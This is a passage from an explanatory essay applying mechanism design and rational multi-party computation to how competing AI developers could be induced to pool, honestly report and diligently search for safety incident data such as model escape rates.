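McGrew and colleagues assume that each party ranks the motives strictly. It pursues the first as far as it can and uses the second only to break ties, and so on down the list. Four motives have 24 possible orderings. For each one, McGrew and colleagues ask which functions are non-cooperatively computable (NCC), meaning that every party does best by telling the truth if the others do. They cover only yes-or-no inputs and results, and the 24 orderings collapse to four cases:

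| Ordering | How many | Which functions are NCC |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity above correctness | 12 | None |
| Correctness first | 6 | Those that are neither reversible nor dominated |
| Privacy above correctness, and correctness above exclusivity | 4 | As for correctness first, if no party can ever deduce another's input |
| Voyeurism first, correctness second | 2 | As for correctness first, if either input would teach a party equally much about the others |

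A function is reversible if some party can always work out what the result would have been had it entered the opposite answer. Suppose each of the five developers answers whether its rate is above 5, and the centre announces whether the number of yeses is odd. Any developer can lie and then reverse the announced result to get the true one, while the others are left with the wrong result. A function is dominated if some input settles the result by itself. If the question is whether *any* developer has a rate above 5, C knows before the computation starts that the answer is yes, because its own rate is above 5. It loses nothing by entering no, and its rivals may be misled.

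Asking whether at least three of the five are above 5 avoids both problems. A developer that lies risks getting the wrong answer in the cases where its input matters, and can't tell afterwards whether this was one of them. The question also passes the privacy test, since no developer can be certain of another's answer. With three developers and a threshold of two, it would fail because a developer that entered no and saw yes would know that both rivals had entered yes.

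McGrew and colleagues also analyse a stricter kind of privacy, in which a party minds any change in what others believe about its input. Even the five-developer question then fails, since a yes makes it more likely that each developer is above 5. Some functions still pass, such as one for seven parties that returns yes if exactly one, two, four or five of them entered no, where each party is equally likely to enter yes or no. A safety team is unlikely to want that information. Developers who value this stricter privacy above learning the answer probably can't be persuaded to compute anything useful.

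A voyeuristic party is tempted to enter whichever answer it expects to reveal more about the others. It has no reason to do this when the computation checks whether all the answers match and each party's answer is equally likely to be yes or no, because a match reveals everyone's answer whichever one the party entered.

The theory assumes that all parties have the same ordering and that their inputs are statistically independent. Independence is doubtful for developers that use similar training methods and face similar attacks. Strict ranking is also unrealistic, because real companies make trade-offs. Suppose D values learning the result at 10 and loses 1 for each rival that learns it. If all five developers learn it, D gets 10 − 4 = 6, more than the 0 it gets if nobody does. If D instead loses 3 for each rival, it gets 10 − 12 = −2 and would rather nobody learned the result. At that same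 loss per rival, D would get 4 with only two rivals and be willing to go ahead. A developer that wants exclusivity can therefore be willing to join a small pool but not a larger one.

All four motives concern what the parties themselves know. E may care much more about what customers and regulators, who submit no data, will do with the result. It might be happy for A to know the true mean as long as the published mean is low. This fifth motive falls outside the theory but could be the strongest of the five when the statistic is an incident rate.

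### Buried treasure or free television

Halpern and Teague assume that each party wants first to learn the result and second for as few others as possible to learn it. Desmedt and Slinko argue that these preferences fit a rivalrous and excludable good, such as buried treasure. At the end of an MPC protocol, parties hold shares of the output, and they may refuse to reveal them if the output is such a good. If all five developers reveal their shares and any three are enough to reconstruct the output, none can gain by withholding alone, so universal refusal is not the only Nash equilibrium, contrary to Desmedt and Slinko's claim. But the equilibrium in which everyone reveals is fragile, because withholding weakly dominates revealing.

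For a good that everyone can use at once, Desmedt and Slinko find different equilibria. With the earlier value of 10 and cost of 3, and a threshold of three, it is an equilibrium for exactly three developers to take part. A participant who quit would drop from 7 to 0, and an outsider who joined would drop from 10 to 7. The participants can be any of the ten possible trios. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to take part, since a developer who took part alone would get −3. Desmedt and Slinko assume that the secret is the same whoever helps to recover it, whereas a pooled mean changes when a developer stays out.

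An average incident rate looks like a non-rival good, meaning that one developer's use of it doesn't reduce its value to another. C learns whether its own rate of 6 is unusual, and learns just as much if D also sees the average. C may even benefit from D's knowing, because a serious escape at D could bring public distrust or hasty regulation on the whole industry. The same is true of the share of developers whose models a particular attack defeats.

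A comparison of containment methods would be more rivalrous. A developer that had paid to discover the best method could lose customers once others copied it. The autonomous-vehicle companies thought about their safety knowledge this way. The lowest pretraining loss in the industry would be more rivalrous still, since it would show each developer how far behind the leader it was. Developers would learn less about the race if they asked only whether anyone had crossed an agreed limit. But a developer that had crossed the limit would already know the answer, so this question is dominated, like the question of whether any rate is above 5.

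### How competition affects sharing

How much exclusivity matters should depend on how closely the companies compete. Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model two firms that can pool the data they use to train machine-learning models. More data lowers a firm's production costs, with diminishing returns. Sharing lowers both firms' costs, but the firm with more data gives up its cost advantage. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm gains from sharing when

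(2 − *γ*) × (its own cost saving) > *γ* × (the cost advantage it gives up).

*γ* measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. In the simplest version, the part of a firm's cost that data can reduce is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the amount of data. If the larger firm has 6 units of data and the smaller has 4, sharing lowers the larger firm's cost by 1/6 − 1/10 = 0.067 but removes its cost advantage of 1/4 − 1/6 = 0.083. The larger firm gains from sharing if *γ* is below about 0.89. If the split is 9 to 1, its cost falls by only 0.011 and it loses an advantage of 0.889, so it gains only if *γ* is below about 0.025, when the products barely compete. The smaller firm gains in both cases.

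Firms are also more willing to share when the learning task is harder, because extra data then remain valuable for longer. If cost falls with the square root of *n* instead, the larger firm in the 6-to-4 case gains from sharing no matter how similar the products are. Firms that compete by setting prices are less willing to share than those that choose quantities. When Tsoy and Konstantinov let firms share only part of their data, a much larger firm shared almost nothing while the smaller one shared everything. They also simulated three and four firms, and again found smaller sharing groups when products were more alike or the task was easier.

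The model concerns training data, which can improve a product directly. A pooled incident rate has much less direct effect on a product, so it should be easier to share. But AI developers sell similar products, and if customers choose partly on safety, the developer with the most agent-hours and the best incident records would learn the least from sharing while standing to lose the most. Its absence would also do the most damage to the pooled rate. The model assumes that firms which agree to share do so honestly, so it can predict which firms will stay out but not which will cheat after joining.

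### From payoffs to free-riding

A developer may fit more than one row of this table, and two developers in the same pool may fit different ones.

| What the developer cares about | Where this is likely | Free-riding to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the result, doesn't mind who else has it, but finds taking part costly | A published average incident rate | Staying out |
| The same, but the main cost is finding its own incidents | Escapes that take long searches of agent logs to find | Shirking |
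| Wants the result first, and then wants rivals not to have it | The lowest pretraining loss in the industry | Misreporting, if it can correct for its own lie; stopping early, if it can send its message last |
| Would give up the result to keep it from rivals | A comparison of containment methods, for the developer with the best one | Staying out, or joining and spoiling the result by misreporting or stopping early |
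| Cares more about hiding its own input than about the result | A small pool, for the developer with the worst record | Staying out, or misreporting if it has to join |
| Most wants to learn rivals' inputs | A small pool of close competitors | Misreporting, by entering whichever input reveals more |
| Cares what customers or regulators do with the result | A published incident rate or a perplexity limit | Misreporting in the convenient direction; shirking, if finding fewer incidents helps; gaming the test without a false report |

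## Getting developers to take part

Anyone can read a published incident rate, whether or not they contributed to it, so each developer has a reason to leave the work and the legal risk to the others. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly by asking what payments could solve it. A pool built on MPC can instead give the result only to the developers that joined.

### Paying for a public good

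Suppose it costs the five developers 30 units of money to set up a pool whose result everyone can read. The result is worth 5 to A, 6 to B, 6 to C, 7 to D and 9 to E. These values are private and have nothing to do with the developers' incident rates. They total 33, so the pool is worth building. If the developers split the cost in proportion to the values they state, an honest E pays 8.18. By stating 7 instead of 9, E cuts its bill to 6.77. If D also understates its value by 2, the stated total falls to 29 and the pool doesn't get built.

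Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no scheme could fully prevent free-riding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) quotes his reason: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". In 1965 Mancur Olson argued that larger groups are less likely to provide a public good, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and each contribution makes less difference. By that argument, free-riding should be less of a problem among five AI developers than among a hundred Boston employers.

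In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed that the right fees can make people state their true values. Under the simplest version of their scheme, the pool goes ahead if the stated values exceed the cost, and each developer pays the cost minus the total that the others stated. Suppose the pool costs 30, the others state a total of 24, and E values the pool at 9. E pays 30 − 24 = 6. If it states 7, it still pays 6. If it states 5, the total drops to 29, the pool fails and E loses its net gain of 3. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If the others' values came to only 20, E could make the pool go ahead by stating 11, but it would then pay 10 for something worth 9 to it.

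The drawback is that the fees don't cover the cost. The five developers pay 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, a total of 18, so an outside funder would have to provide the other 12. Other versions of the scheme can collect too much. The Academy points out that sharing the surplus among the participants would give them a reason to lie again.

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring only that telling the truth be best on average, given what each person expects of the others, rather than in every case. Some people who know how much they value the outcome would expect to lose by taking part, so the scheme works only if participation is mandatory. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) describes a general trade-off in which a designer can get the efficient outcome with a balanced budget or with voluntary participation, but not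 with both.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that, under mild conditions, the probability that a group unanimously approves a worthwhile project tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where these projects required unanimity. The effect could be weak with only five developers, since the theorem describes what happens as the group becomes large.

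### When people can simply stay away

Many of these schemes assume that everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, add an earlier stage at which each person decides whether to join, knowing that the public good will be available to them either way. In one of their examples, two people start with 3 and 4 units of money. If both join, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, which buys 5 units of the public good. The first person's payoff, from the good and their remaining money, is 4.22. If they stay out, they keep all their money and still enjoy the 3 units that the second person buys, for a payoff of 5.20. The second person also does better by staying out, with 6.08 instead of 5.83.

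Saijo and Yamato prove that other payment schemes have the same problem. In groups of more than two, no scheme gives everyone a reason to join in every case if it never makes the existing participants pay more in total when someone new joins. For the standard schemes they study, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer as the group grows, as Olson expected.

Their public good comes in any quantity, so one person's absence only reduces it. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that the results are more hopeful when the good is either provided or not. A pool could make its statistic this kind of good by refusing to run unless all five developers join. In Desmedt and Slinko's model with the earlier numbers, a value of 10 and a cost of 3, raising the threshold from three to five makes every developer's participation decisive. Joining gives each developer 7 and staying out gives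 it nothing, so all five joining is an equilibrium. But the rule also gives every developer a veto, and one that cares about exclusivity might use it.

### Keeping the result from outsiders

Norman argues that excluding people from a shared good unless they pay gives those who value it highly less reason to pretend otherwise. This answers Samuelson, who saw no point in excluding anyone from something that costs nothing to share. With exclusion, a simple fixed fee is close to the best possible scheme in large groups. Each person pays the fee or goes without, and the project goes ahead only if the fees cover its cost.

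A fixed fee can easily fail among five developers. With the values above, a fee of 5 raises 25 and a fee of 6 raises 24, and neither covers the cost of 30. A fee can also exclude a developer unnecessarily. If the pool cost 24 and A valued the result at only 2, the others could cover the cost with a fee of 6 each, and A would go without the result even though including it would cost nothing. This would be particularly bad for a pooled statistic, because the pool would lose A's data as well as its money. It makes more sense to ask developers to contribute data in exchange for the result.

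MPC makes it fairly easy to withhold the statistic from developers who don't take part. In the release step, the participants can send their partial sums only to one another, so an outsider can't compute the result. In *Sharing information with competitors*, Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang (2018) worked out when this is enough to make competitors join.

In the model, each party wants to learn as much as it can while its rivals learn as little as possible. A party's payoff is its own information gain minus the largest gain of any rival. For an average, an estimate's error is its squared distance from the true mean, and a party's gain is the reduction in error compared with using its own figure as the estimate. A's rate is 2 and the true mean is 8, so A starts with an error of 36 and gains 36 by learning the mean. E's rate is 20, so it gains 144. If everyone joins, A's payoff is therefore 36 − 144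 = −108.

Each contributor gets the average of the contributed figures, and non-contributors get nothing. If A stays out, it learns nothing and its gain is zero. The other four get a mean of 9.5, which has a squared error of 2.25, so E's gain drops slightly to 141.75. A's payoff is then −141.75, which is worse than the −108 it would get by contributing.

If the pool publishes the four-party mean instead, A can recover the true mean by adding in its own 2. It gains the full 36 while E still gains only 141.75. A's payoff is then −105.75, so staying out beats joining. The same happens to every developer except D:

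| Developer | Rate | Joins with everyone else | Stays out, result withheld | Stays out, result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −108 | −141.75 | −105.75 |
| B | 4 | −128 | −143 | −127 |
| C | 6 | −140 | −143.75 | −139.75 |
| D | 8 | −144 | −144 | −144 |
| E | 20 | 108 | −27 | 117 |

D's rate happens to equal the mean, so D learns nothing new from the result and doesn't change it by leaving. D is therefore indifferent to joining, and if it knew this, even a tiny drawback would keep it out. In practice, D wouldn't know beforehand that its rate was the average, so it would expect to learn something.

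The proof compares what a developer loses by staying out with what each rival loses. Let *d* be the distance between the developer's rate and the true mean of all *n* developers. If it stays out, it gives up a gain of *d*². Its absence also moves the others' mean by *d*/(*n* − 1), which reduces each rival's gain by *d*²/(*n* − 1)². With five developers that is *d*²/16, so the developer loses sixteen times as much as any rival does. Joining is therefore at least as good as staying out whatever the rates are, and A doesn't need to guess them. A would still join if it gave its top rival's gain ten times the weight of its own. Brânzei and colleagues note that the argument also works for other powers of the distance.

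### Where the rule stops working

A joins only because it can't stop the others from computing the statistic. Without a pool, everyone's payoff would be 0, which A, B, C and D all prefer to what they get when everyone joins. Only E is better off with everyone in the pool. A pool that required unanimity would therefore collapse among developers with these preferences, although unanimity helped when they cared only about their own benefit and cost.

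Brânzei and colleagues state that joining is best whatever the others do, but they prove this only for the case where all the others join. The stronger statement is false in the example. Suppose E stays out on legal advice. A, B, C and D would get a mean of 5, which is further from the true mean than D's own 8. D gets −36 by joining and −20 by leaving. With D gone, C gets −32 by staying in and −11 by leaving. Once C leaves too, B gets −20 by staying in and 0 by leaving, so only A remains. The developers couldn't calculate this in advance without knowing one another's rates, but they might well suspect that a pool without the worst performer would mislead them. An organiser should probably get firm commitments from all the major developers before starting.

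The participants also have to keep the result to themselves. If A stays out and B tells A the mean of 9.5, B's payoff doesn't change, because A's gain would be only 36 and E's would still be the largest. B could therefore sell the result to A without losing anything. E would object, since A would become its best-informed rival. A contract with penalties for leaking would help, though it may be hard to prove who leaked a single number.

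Publication has benefits that this model leaves out. Regulators, customers and researchers would learn from an industry-wide escape rate, and withholding it from A means withholding it from them too, unless contributors can trust them not to pass it on. A reasonable compromise might be to give contributors the result at once and everyone else a year later. Developers would still have a reason to join if the figures went out of date quickly.

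In this model, a developer either enters its true figure or stays out. Brânzei and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could sign the inputs to make this assumption realistic. Their rule deals with developers staying out but does not stop them from lying.

They also study lists, which a mechanism can share out in parts. Suppose one developer knows ten jailbreaks that another doesn't, and the second knows three that the first doesn't. The mechanism gives each of them three new ones, so neither gains an advantage from the exchange. For three parties, they found a mechanism that works even if parties hide some of their items. For larger groups, they found one only for the case where each party submits all of its items or none. An average is a single number, but a mechanism can still give some parties a better or earlier version of it than others.

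### Delivering results in order

Azar, Goldwasser and Park (2016), in *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties*, use both time and quality to reward participants. Their main example is a group of research teams that pool data but publish separately. The mechanism gives results to one team at a time, each more accurate than the last. Each team then publishes and gets credit for how much it improves on the previous publication. Later publications earn less credit, and a team joins only if it expects at least as much credit as it could get working alone.

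Suppose three developers could earn 3, 2 and 1 alone, pooling their data is worth 10 in total, and credit shrinks by 20 per cent with each step, including the first. If the developer that could earn 3 goes first, it needs an improvement of 3/0.8 = 3.75. The next needs 2/0.64 = 3.13 and the last needs 1/0.512 = 1.95. Together they need 8.83, which is less than the 10 available. In the opposite order they need 10.23, so the collaboration fails. The developers with the best alternatives should go first, because delay adds most to the improvement they need. Developers may also learn from earlier publications and improve their own, which makes it harder to leave enough credit for whoever comes next.

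The model works best when participants can learn much more from pooled data than from the separate datasets. The motivating case is the search for genes linked to schizophrenia, where researchers made many discoveries only after institutes combined their patient data. AI developers might be in a similar position if they were looking for rare warning signs before an escape and none had recorded enough escapes to find a pattern.

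Estimating a mean is the standard case where the model fails, because each new observation adds less than the last. Azar and colleagues set the reward for *N* observations at 1 − 1/*N*, if a single observation has a variance of 1. Five developers with ten observations each could earn 0.9 apiece alone, or 4.5 in total. The fifty observations pooled earn only 0.98, so no division of the credit can give every developer the 0.9 it could earn alone.

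This result is less discouraging for a pooled incident rate than it looks. The model sets each developer's payoff from working alone to what it would earn by publishing first, but five developers can't all be first. It also assumes that all developers are sampling the same quantity, but A would learn little about E's containment from ten thousand more hours of its own logs. The result seems more relevant to quantities that every developer can measure for itself, such as how often a known attack defeats a particular open model.

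### Ordered and delayed MPC

Azar and colleagues also show how to deliver results in order without a trusted party. The parties first use ordinary MPC to compute the results and the order, but keep both secret-shared. They then run another computation for each position in the order. Each time, every party enters its shares and a fresh random mask, and the protocol publicly outputs one masked value per party. When the parties remove their masks, the one whose turn it is finds its result and the others find a blank. Nobody learns anyone else's position, which matters because the order depends on the private inputs and could reveal something about them.

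If most parties follow the protocol, everyone gets their result in turn. If most don't, the protocol may break down partway, and it guarantees only that the parties who already have results are earlier in the order than those who don't. Azar and colleagues call this prefix-fairness. It would be of little help to the developer in fifth place, since the first four would already have their results and no selfish reason to continue.

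The parties can create delays by exchanging a fixed number of meaningless messages between the delivery of one party's result and the next. This is simple, but everyone must stay online until the last party has its result. Alternatively, they can use time-lock puzzles, which hide data behind a calculation with a known number of steps. Each step needs the answer to the previous one, so a party can't finish sooner by using more chips at once. All the parties receive their puzzles together and can then disconnect.

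Some computers take each step faster than others, so the waiting times have to grow quickly to preserve the order. If one developer may be up to twice as fast as another, and the gap between results must be at least ten steps, the construction makes each puzzle 21 times as long as the one before. The five puzzles take 1, 21, 441, 9,261 and 194,481 steps. At one step per second, the first developer gets its result after one second and the last after about 54 hours. If the speeds differ by more than expected, the results stay private and correct but may arrive in the wrong order.

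Azar and colleagues defend giving participants worse or later results because they might not collaborate otherwise. That is reasonable when participants are competing for scientific credit or a trading advantage. But seeing an average escape rate a few days early is worth little, and a delay long enough to matter could keep a developer from noticing that its containment is failing. The contributors-only rule is simpler and probably enough to get developers to take part.

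### Running the pool every year

If a pool runs every year, its members can punish a developer next year for staying out this year, so they can publish the result and still give everyone a reason to join. Suppose the five developers publish their mean each year, with the same rates and payoffs as before. If A ever stays out, the others stop publishing and never let it back in.

By staying out, A gains 2.25 once, the difference between −105.75 and −108. In every later year it gets −141.75 instead of −108 and so loses 33.75. How it weighs these depends on its discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of one unit of payoff a year from now. The future losses are worth 33.75 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, so A keeps joining if

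33.75 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2.25, which means *δ* ≥ 2.25/36 = 1/16.

Even a very impatient developer would meet this condition. The threshold is the same for B, C and E, because the gain from staying out and the later loss are both proportional to *d*². D is indifferent, as before.

If joining costs each developer 3 a year on the same scale, the threshold rises to 0.08 for E, 0.15 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.81 for C, and D never joins. The developers closest to the average are the hardest to keep because they learn the least. *δ* also has to allow for the chance that the pool will shut down. A developer that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and gives the pool an even chance of surviving each year has a *δ* of 0.45. This is below C's threshold, so C would leave.

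The other developers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that members of a large group often harm themselves if they punish free-riders by refusing to cooperate. Excluding A would leave the other four with a mean of 9.5 instead of 8. In Brânzei and colleagues' model, they don't mind the less accurate estimate because their strongest rival's gets worse by the same amount, but safety teams that wanted an accurate figure would mind. Those teams might prefer to exclude A for only a year or two.

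Threatening to end the pool would be a mistake. Without the pool, developer A would get 0 a year instead of −108, so ending it would reward A. The threat would deter only E, the one developer that the pool leaves better off.

Repeating the computation helps deter developers from staying out, because everyone can see who did. It does much less to deter a developer from joining and entering a false number, which the others may never discover.

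### Making participation compulsory

Requiring developers to take part removes the constraint behind most of the negative results above. The fees of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet become workable, so the developers can cover the pool's cost without outside money. The pool can publish its result immediately, since it no longer needs to withhold anything to attract members. Mandatory participation also avoids the bias that arises when the worst performers stay away.

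As alternatives to a legal duty, a government could buy only from developers that contribute, or an industry standards body could make contributing a condition of membership. In the example, the penalty for staying out of a published pool has to outweigh a gain of 9 for E and 2.25 for A, plus the costs and legal exposure each avoids. If contributing costs 3, the penalty has to exceed 12 for E and 5.25 for A, before counting legal exposure. For a developer with a bad record, legal exposure could be much larger than either figure, so promising some legal protection might achieve more than a bigger penalty.

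A duty to join must also cover every important developer. If E operates outside the regulator's jurisdiction, it can still stay out and correct the published mean for its own absence. Existing reporting laws in California and the EU fall well short of such a duty.

Compulsory participation brings in developers who would rather the pool didn't exist, and some of them will look for other ways to protect themselves. If nobody checks the inputs, A can enter 12 instead of 2. The published mean becomes 10, A privately corrects it to 8, and A's payoff rises from −108 to −104. A developer can also join as required but put little effort into finding its own incidents.

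## Getting developers to look for incidents

A developer doesn't know its own incident rate until its staff have searched the logs of what its agents did. If the other developers search carefully, a developer that guesses its own rate can get almost as good a result without doing the work. The models of rational MPC described so far leave out this kind of shirking.

*Overcoming free riding in multi-party computations* (Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2006) models parties who each have a secret, either 0 or 1, and can either spend resources to learn it or guess. The secrets are independent, and everyone knows how likely each one is to be a 1. A centre collects the answers and computes a yes-or-no function of them, such as whether most are 1s. The function is anonymous, meaning that it depends only on how many parties answered 1. Everyone wants the correct result, and nobody minds who else has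 it.

### When guessing beats searching

In the main example, an economics department is considering a candidate who has written 11 papers. Each of the 11 committee members gets one to read. Each paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and the department will make an offer if most are good. A correct decision is worth $1,000 to each member, and reading a paper costs $400 of their time. If everyone reads, each member nets $600.

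A member is pivotal, meaning that their report changes the result, only if the other ten split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time. If the others read, a member who guesses is therefore certain to get the right decision three-quarters of the time and has an even chance of getting it the rest of the time. Guessing is worth 0.75 × $1,000 + 0.25 × $500 = $875, so it beats reading. If all 11 members reason this way, the decision is no better than a coin toss and each gets $500, less than if they had all read.

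If a party is pivotal with probability *p* and its guess is right with probability *q*, searching raises its chance of a correct result by *p*(1 − *q*). For a committee member the increase is about 0.125, so the member would read only if reading cost less than about $125.

The same formula applies to five developers who want to know whether at least three of them have incident rates above 5. If each developer is equally likely to be above 5 or not, the other four split evenly with probability 0.375, and searching is worthwhile if it costs less than 19 per cent of what the result is worth. If everyone instead thinks each developer has an 80 per cent chance of being at 5 or below, the probability of an even split falls to 0.15, and a developer that answers "no" without looking is usually right. Searching is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about 3 per cent of what the result is worth.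 So a developer that is confident it has had no serious incidents has very little reason to check.

Some functions make every party pivotal. If the committee wanted to know whether the number of good papers was odd, each report would always affect the answer, and members would read at any cost up to $500. But this is also the reversible function from earlier, so a developer can lie in its report and still learn the true answer. A function that encourages searching may therefore also encourage misreporting when developers care about exclusivity.

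### Asking in sequence

A centre can sometimes make a party pivotal by asking it later. Suppose four parties want to know whether their secrets all match, and the correct answer is worth 1 to each. Each secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Three parties can look theirs up for free, but the fourth must pay 0.4. If the centre asks everyone at once, the fourth is pivotal only when the other three match, which happens with probability 1/4. Its expected payoff is 0.875 from guessing and 0.6 from searching, so it guesses.

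If the centre asks the other three first, they disagree three-quarters of the time, and the answer is already no. Otherwise, the centre tells the fourth party that the answer is still open, so that party knows its own report will decide it. Guessing would give it 0.5 and searching gives it 0.6, so it searches.

Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz look for mechanisms with an equilibrium in which the result is certain to be correct. They prove that if any such mechanism exists, there is one that tells each party only whether the answer is already settled. This is because a party that would search after hearing any of the more detailed messages would also search after hearing only that the answer is still open. With three parties, the designer therefore needs to consider only 12 mechanisms instead of about 1.6 billion.

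The result suits MPC well because the developers could compute the one-word message from secret-shared answers and reveal it only to the next developer in line. The message still leaks some information. In the question about rates above 5, if the fifth developer hears that the answer is still open, it learns that exactly two of the other four said yes.

The best order for asking the parties depends on how they communicate. If the centre talks to each party privately and must fix the order in advance, it should ask them in order of search cost, lowest first. This is because a later party's answer is more likely to decide the result if it is still open. But a fixed order isn't always enough. In one three-party example, the mechanism works only if the first party's answer determines who goes next.

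Over a broadcast channel, where everyone hears every answer, the centre should start with the highest-cost party that is willing to search. At any point, all the remaining parties have the same chance of being pivotal, and this sets the highest cost that any of them would accept. The centre asks the party with the highest cost below that limit and saves those with lower costs for later, when the limit may be lower. In the four-party example, the party with a cost of 0.4 isn't willing at the start, so it still goes last. *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2012) adds a fast test of whether any mechanism of this kind would work. But a broadcast reveals everyone's answers, which MPC is meant to keep private.

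If all the parties have the same cost of searching, asking them in a predetermined order works no better than asking them all at once, so it would not help the hiring committee. The party that goes first knows no more than it would if everyone answered together, so it has no more reason to search.

A secret random order can help even when developers have equal costs. Suppose two developers want to know whether both of their sandboxes withstand a new attack. Each sandbox has an even chance of withstanding it, and testing costs 0.3 of what the answer is worth. A developer that knows it is going first is pivotal only if the other's sandbox holds, so testing is worth 0.25, less than it costs, and the developer guesses instead. If the centre secretly tosses a coin to choose the order and tells a developer only that the answer is still open, there is a two-in-three chance that the developer is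 first and a one-in-three chance that it is second and the other sandbox has already held. Its chance of being pivotal is then ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔. This raises the value of testing to 0.33, so the developer tests.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is rivalry. In the earlier example, the result was worth 10 to D, but D's dislike of rivals learning it cut that to 6, or to −2 if the dislike was stronger. If a wrong result is worth nothing to anyone, the drop from 10 to 6 lowers the most D would pay to search by 40 per cent. At −2, D wouldn't search even if searching were free, and might prefer to guess, hoping to make the result wrong.

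In the model, a party's secret matters only for the joint result. A real developer has a reason to search for escapes even without a pool, because it can fix the causes of those it finds, though legal risk is a reason not to search. The model's sequential mechanisms save effort by skipping parties whose answers are no longer needed, but this would be bad for safety if those developers then never looked for their own escapes.

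The function must be anonymous, which also rules out a rate weighted by agent-hours, because a developer with more hours would have more influence. Each secret is a single bit that a party either learns or doesn't, whereas an incident rate can take many values and developers can search for incidents with any amount of care.

### How much searching a mean attracts

In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) work out how much data self-interested parties would collect to estimate a mean. Suppose each log gives a noisy reading of the incident rate, with variance *σ*², and costs *c* to review. If the developers review *N* logs in total, the pooled estimate has variance *σ*²/*N*. Each developer wants to minimise this variance plus its own reviewing costs.

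One more log reduces the error variance by about *σ*²/*N*². A developer will review it only if this is more than *c*, so reviewing stops when

*σ*²/*N*² = *c*, which means *N* = *σ*/√*c*.

This is the total for the whole pool, and it is no more than a single developer would review on its own. But each extra log benefits all *m* developers. To minimise their combined errors and costs, they should continue until

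*mσ*²/*N*² = *c*, which means *N* = *σ*√(*m*/*c*).

The amount of data that would be best for the group is √*m* times what *m* self-interested developers collect. Five developers therefore collect 1/√5, or 45 per cent, of that amount, and a hundred would collect only 10 per cent. If *σ*² is 100 and *c* is 0.01, for example, five developers review 100 logs between them when they should review 224.

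Chen and colleagues assume that everyone samples from the same distribution, whereas E's escape rate is ten times A's. The √*m* gap doesn't depend on this assumption. If the statistic is the simple mean of five different rates, each estimated from its developer's own logs, a developer that reviews *n* logs contributes *σ*²/(25*n*) to the error variance. Acting alone, it stops at *n* = *σ*/(5√*c*), which is 20 logs in the example. The group would want it to review *σ*/√(5*c*), or about 45. The totals across the five developers are again 100 and 224 logs, but now no developer can leave all the work to another, because nobody else has its logs.

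### Rewarding data with accuracy

A pool can give some developers a more accurate result than others, so it could use accuracy to reward searching. If nobody can fake a log, it is enough to give the result only to developers that submit at least 45 reviewed logs. Chen and colleagues show that all the developers would comply with this rule, which gives the joint optimum.

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes a more gradual reward. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model while keeping their raw data to themselves. If every party receives the same model and their collection costs differ, only the party with the lowest cost collects any data. Under the paper's rule, a party that collects no more than it would alone gets a model only as good as its own data could produce. Each extra piece of data then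 earns an improvement worth slightly more than that piece costs to collect, until the party receives the full accuracy of the pooled data.

The rule produces as much data as possible while leaving each developer exactly as well off as it would be working alone. In the five-developer example, each would review about 189 logs, more than four times the joint optimum, and the entire benefit of pooling would go into a more accurate result. That might suit a regulator, but in a voluntary pool even a small cost of joining would keep developers out. The rule also requires the organiser to know each developer's costs, although another version of it does not.

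Developers could also swap data in pairs. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) describes a contract under which each party receives as much data from another as it gives, up to the smaller of their two amounts. If E reviews 10 logs and the others review 45 each, E gets 10 from each of them and has 50 in total, while each of the others has 190. If E reviewed one more log, it would gain five, exactly the multiple needed to make its private incentive match the group's.

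When the developers' costs are equal, this contract has an equilibrium at the joint optimum. It also has worse equilibria, including one in which the developers review only 100 logs in total, because nobody gains by reviewing more than everyone else. All the developers prefer the best equilibrium, so an organiser could probably get them there by announcing a target of 45. Hakim and colleagues prove that parties have no reason to lie about their costs or how much they value data, but they assume that the data are real.

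Faked logs are a serious problem for all these rules. A developer could review nothing, invent 45 logs and remove their effect from the mean it receives. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation. The developer multiplies the mean by the total number of logs, subtracts the sum of its invented values and divides by the number of logs that remain. It gets an accurate estimate, while everyone else's includes the invented logs.

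Chen and colleagues designed a mechanism to make faking unprofitable. It compares each developer's logs with a random sample of the others'. The developer receives this sample intact, but the rest of the others' data arrives with added noise, which increases with the difference between the developer's average and the sample's. Reviewing 45 logs and submitting them honestly is then an equilibrium, and nobody does worse than by working alone. The combined errors and costs are at most twice the minimum.

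Honest developers also receive some noise, because two honest samples differ by chance. For five developers with the costs above, the results are:

| Arrangement | Logs each developer reviews | Error variance | Error plus own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary pool, with everyone following self-interest | 20 on average | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Minimum of 45 real logs | 45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
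| Karimireddy and colleagues' rule | 189 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Hakim and colleagues' swaps, best equilibrium | 45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Chen and colleagues' noise | 45 | 0.94 | 1.38 |

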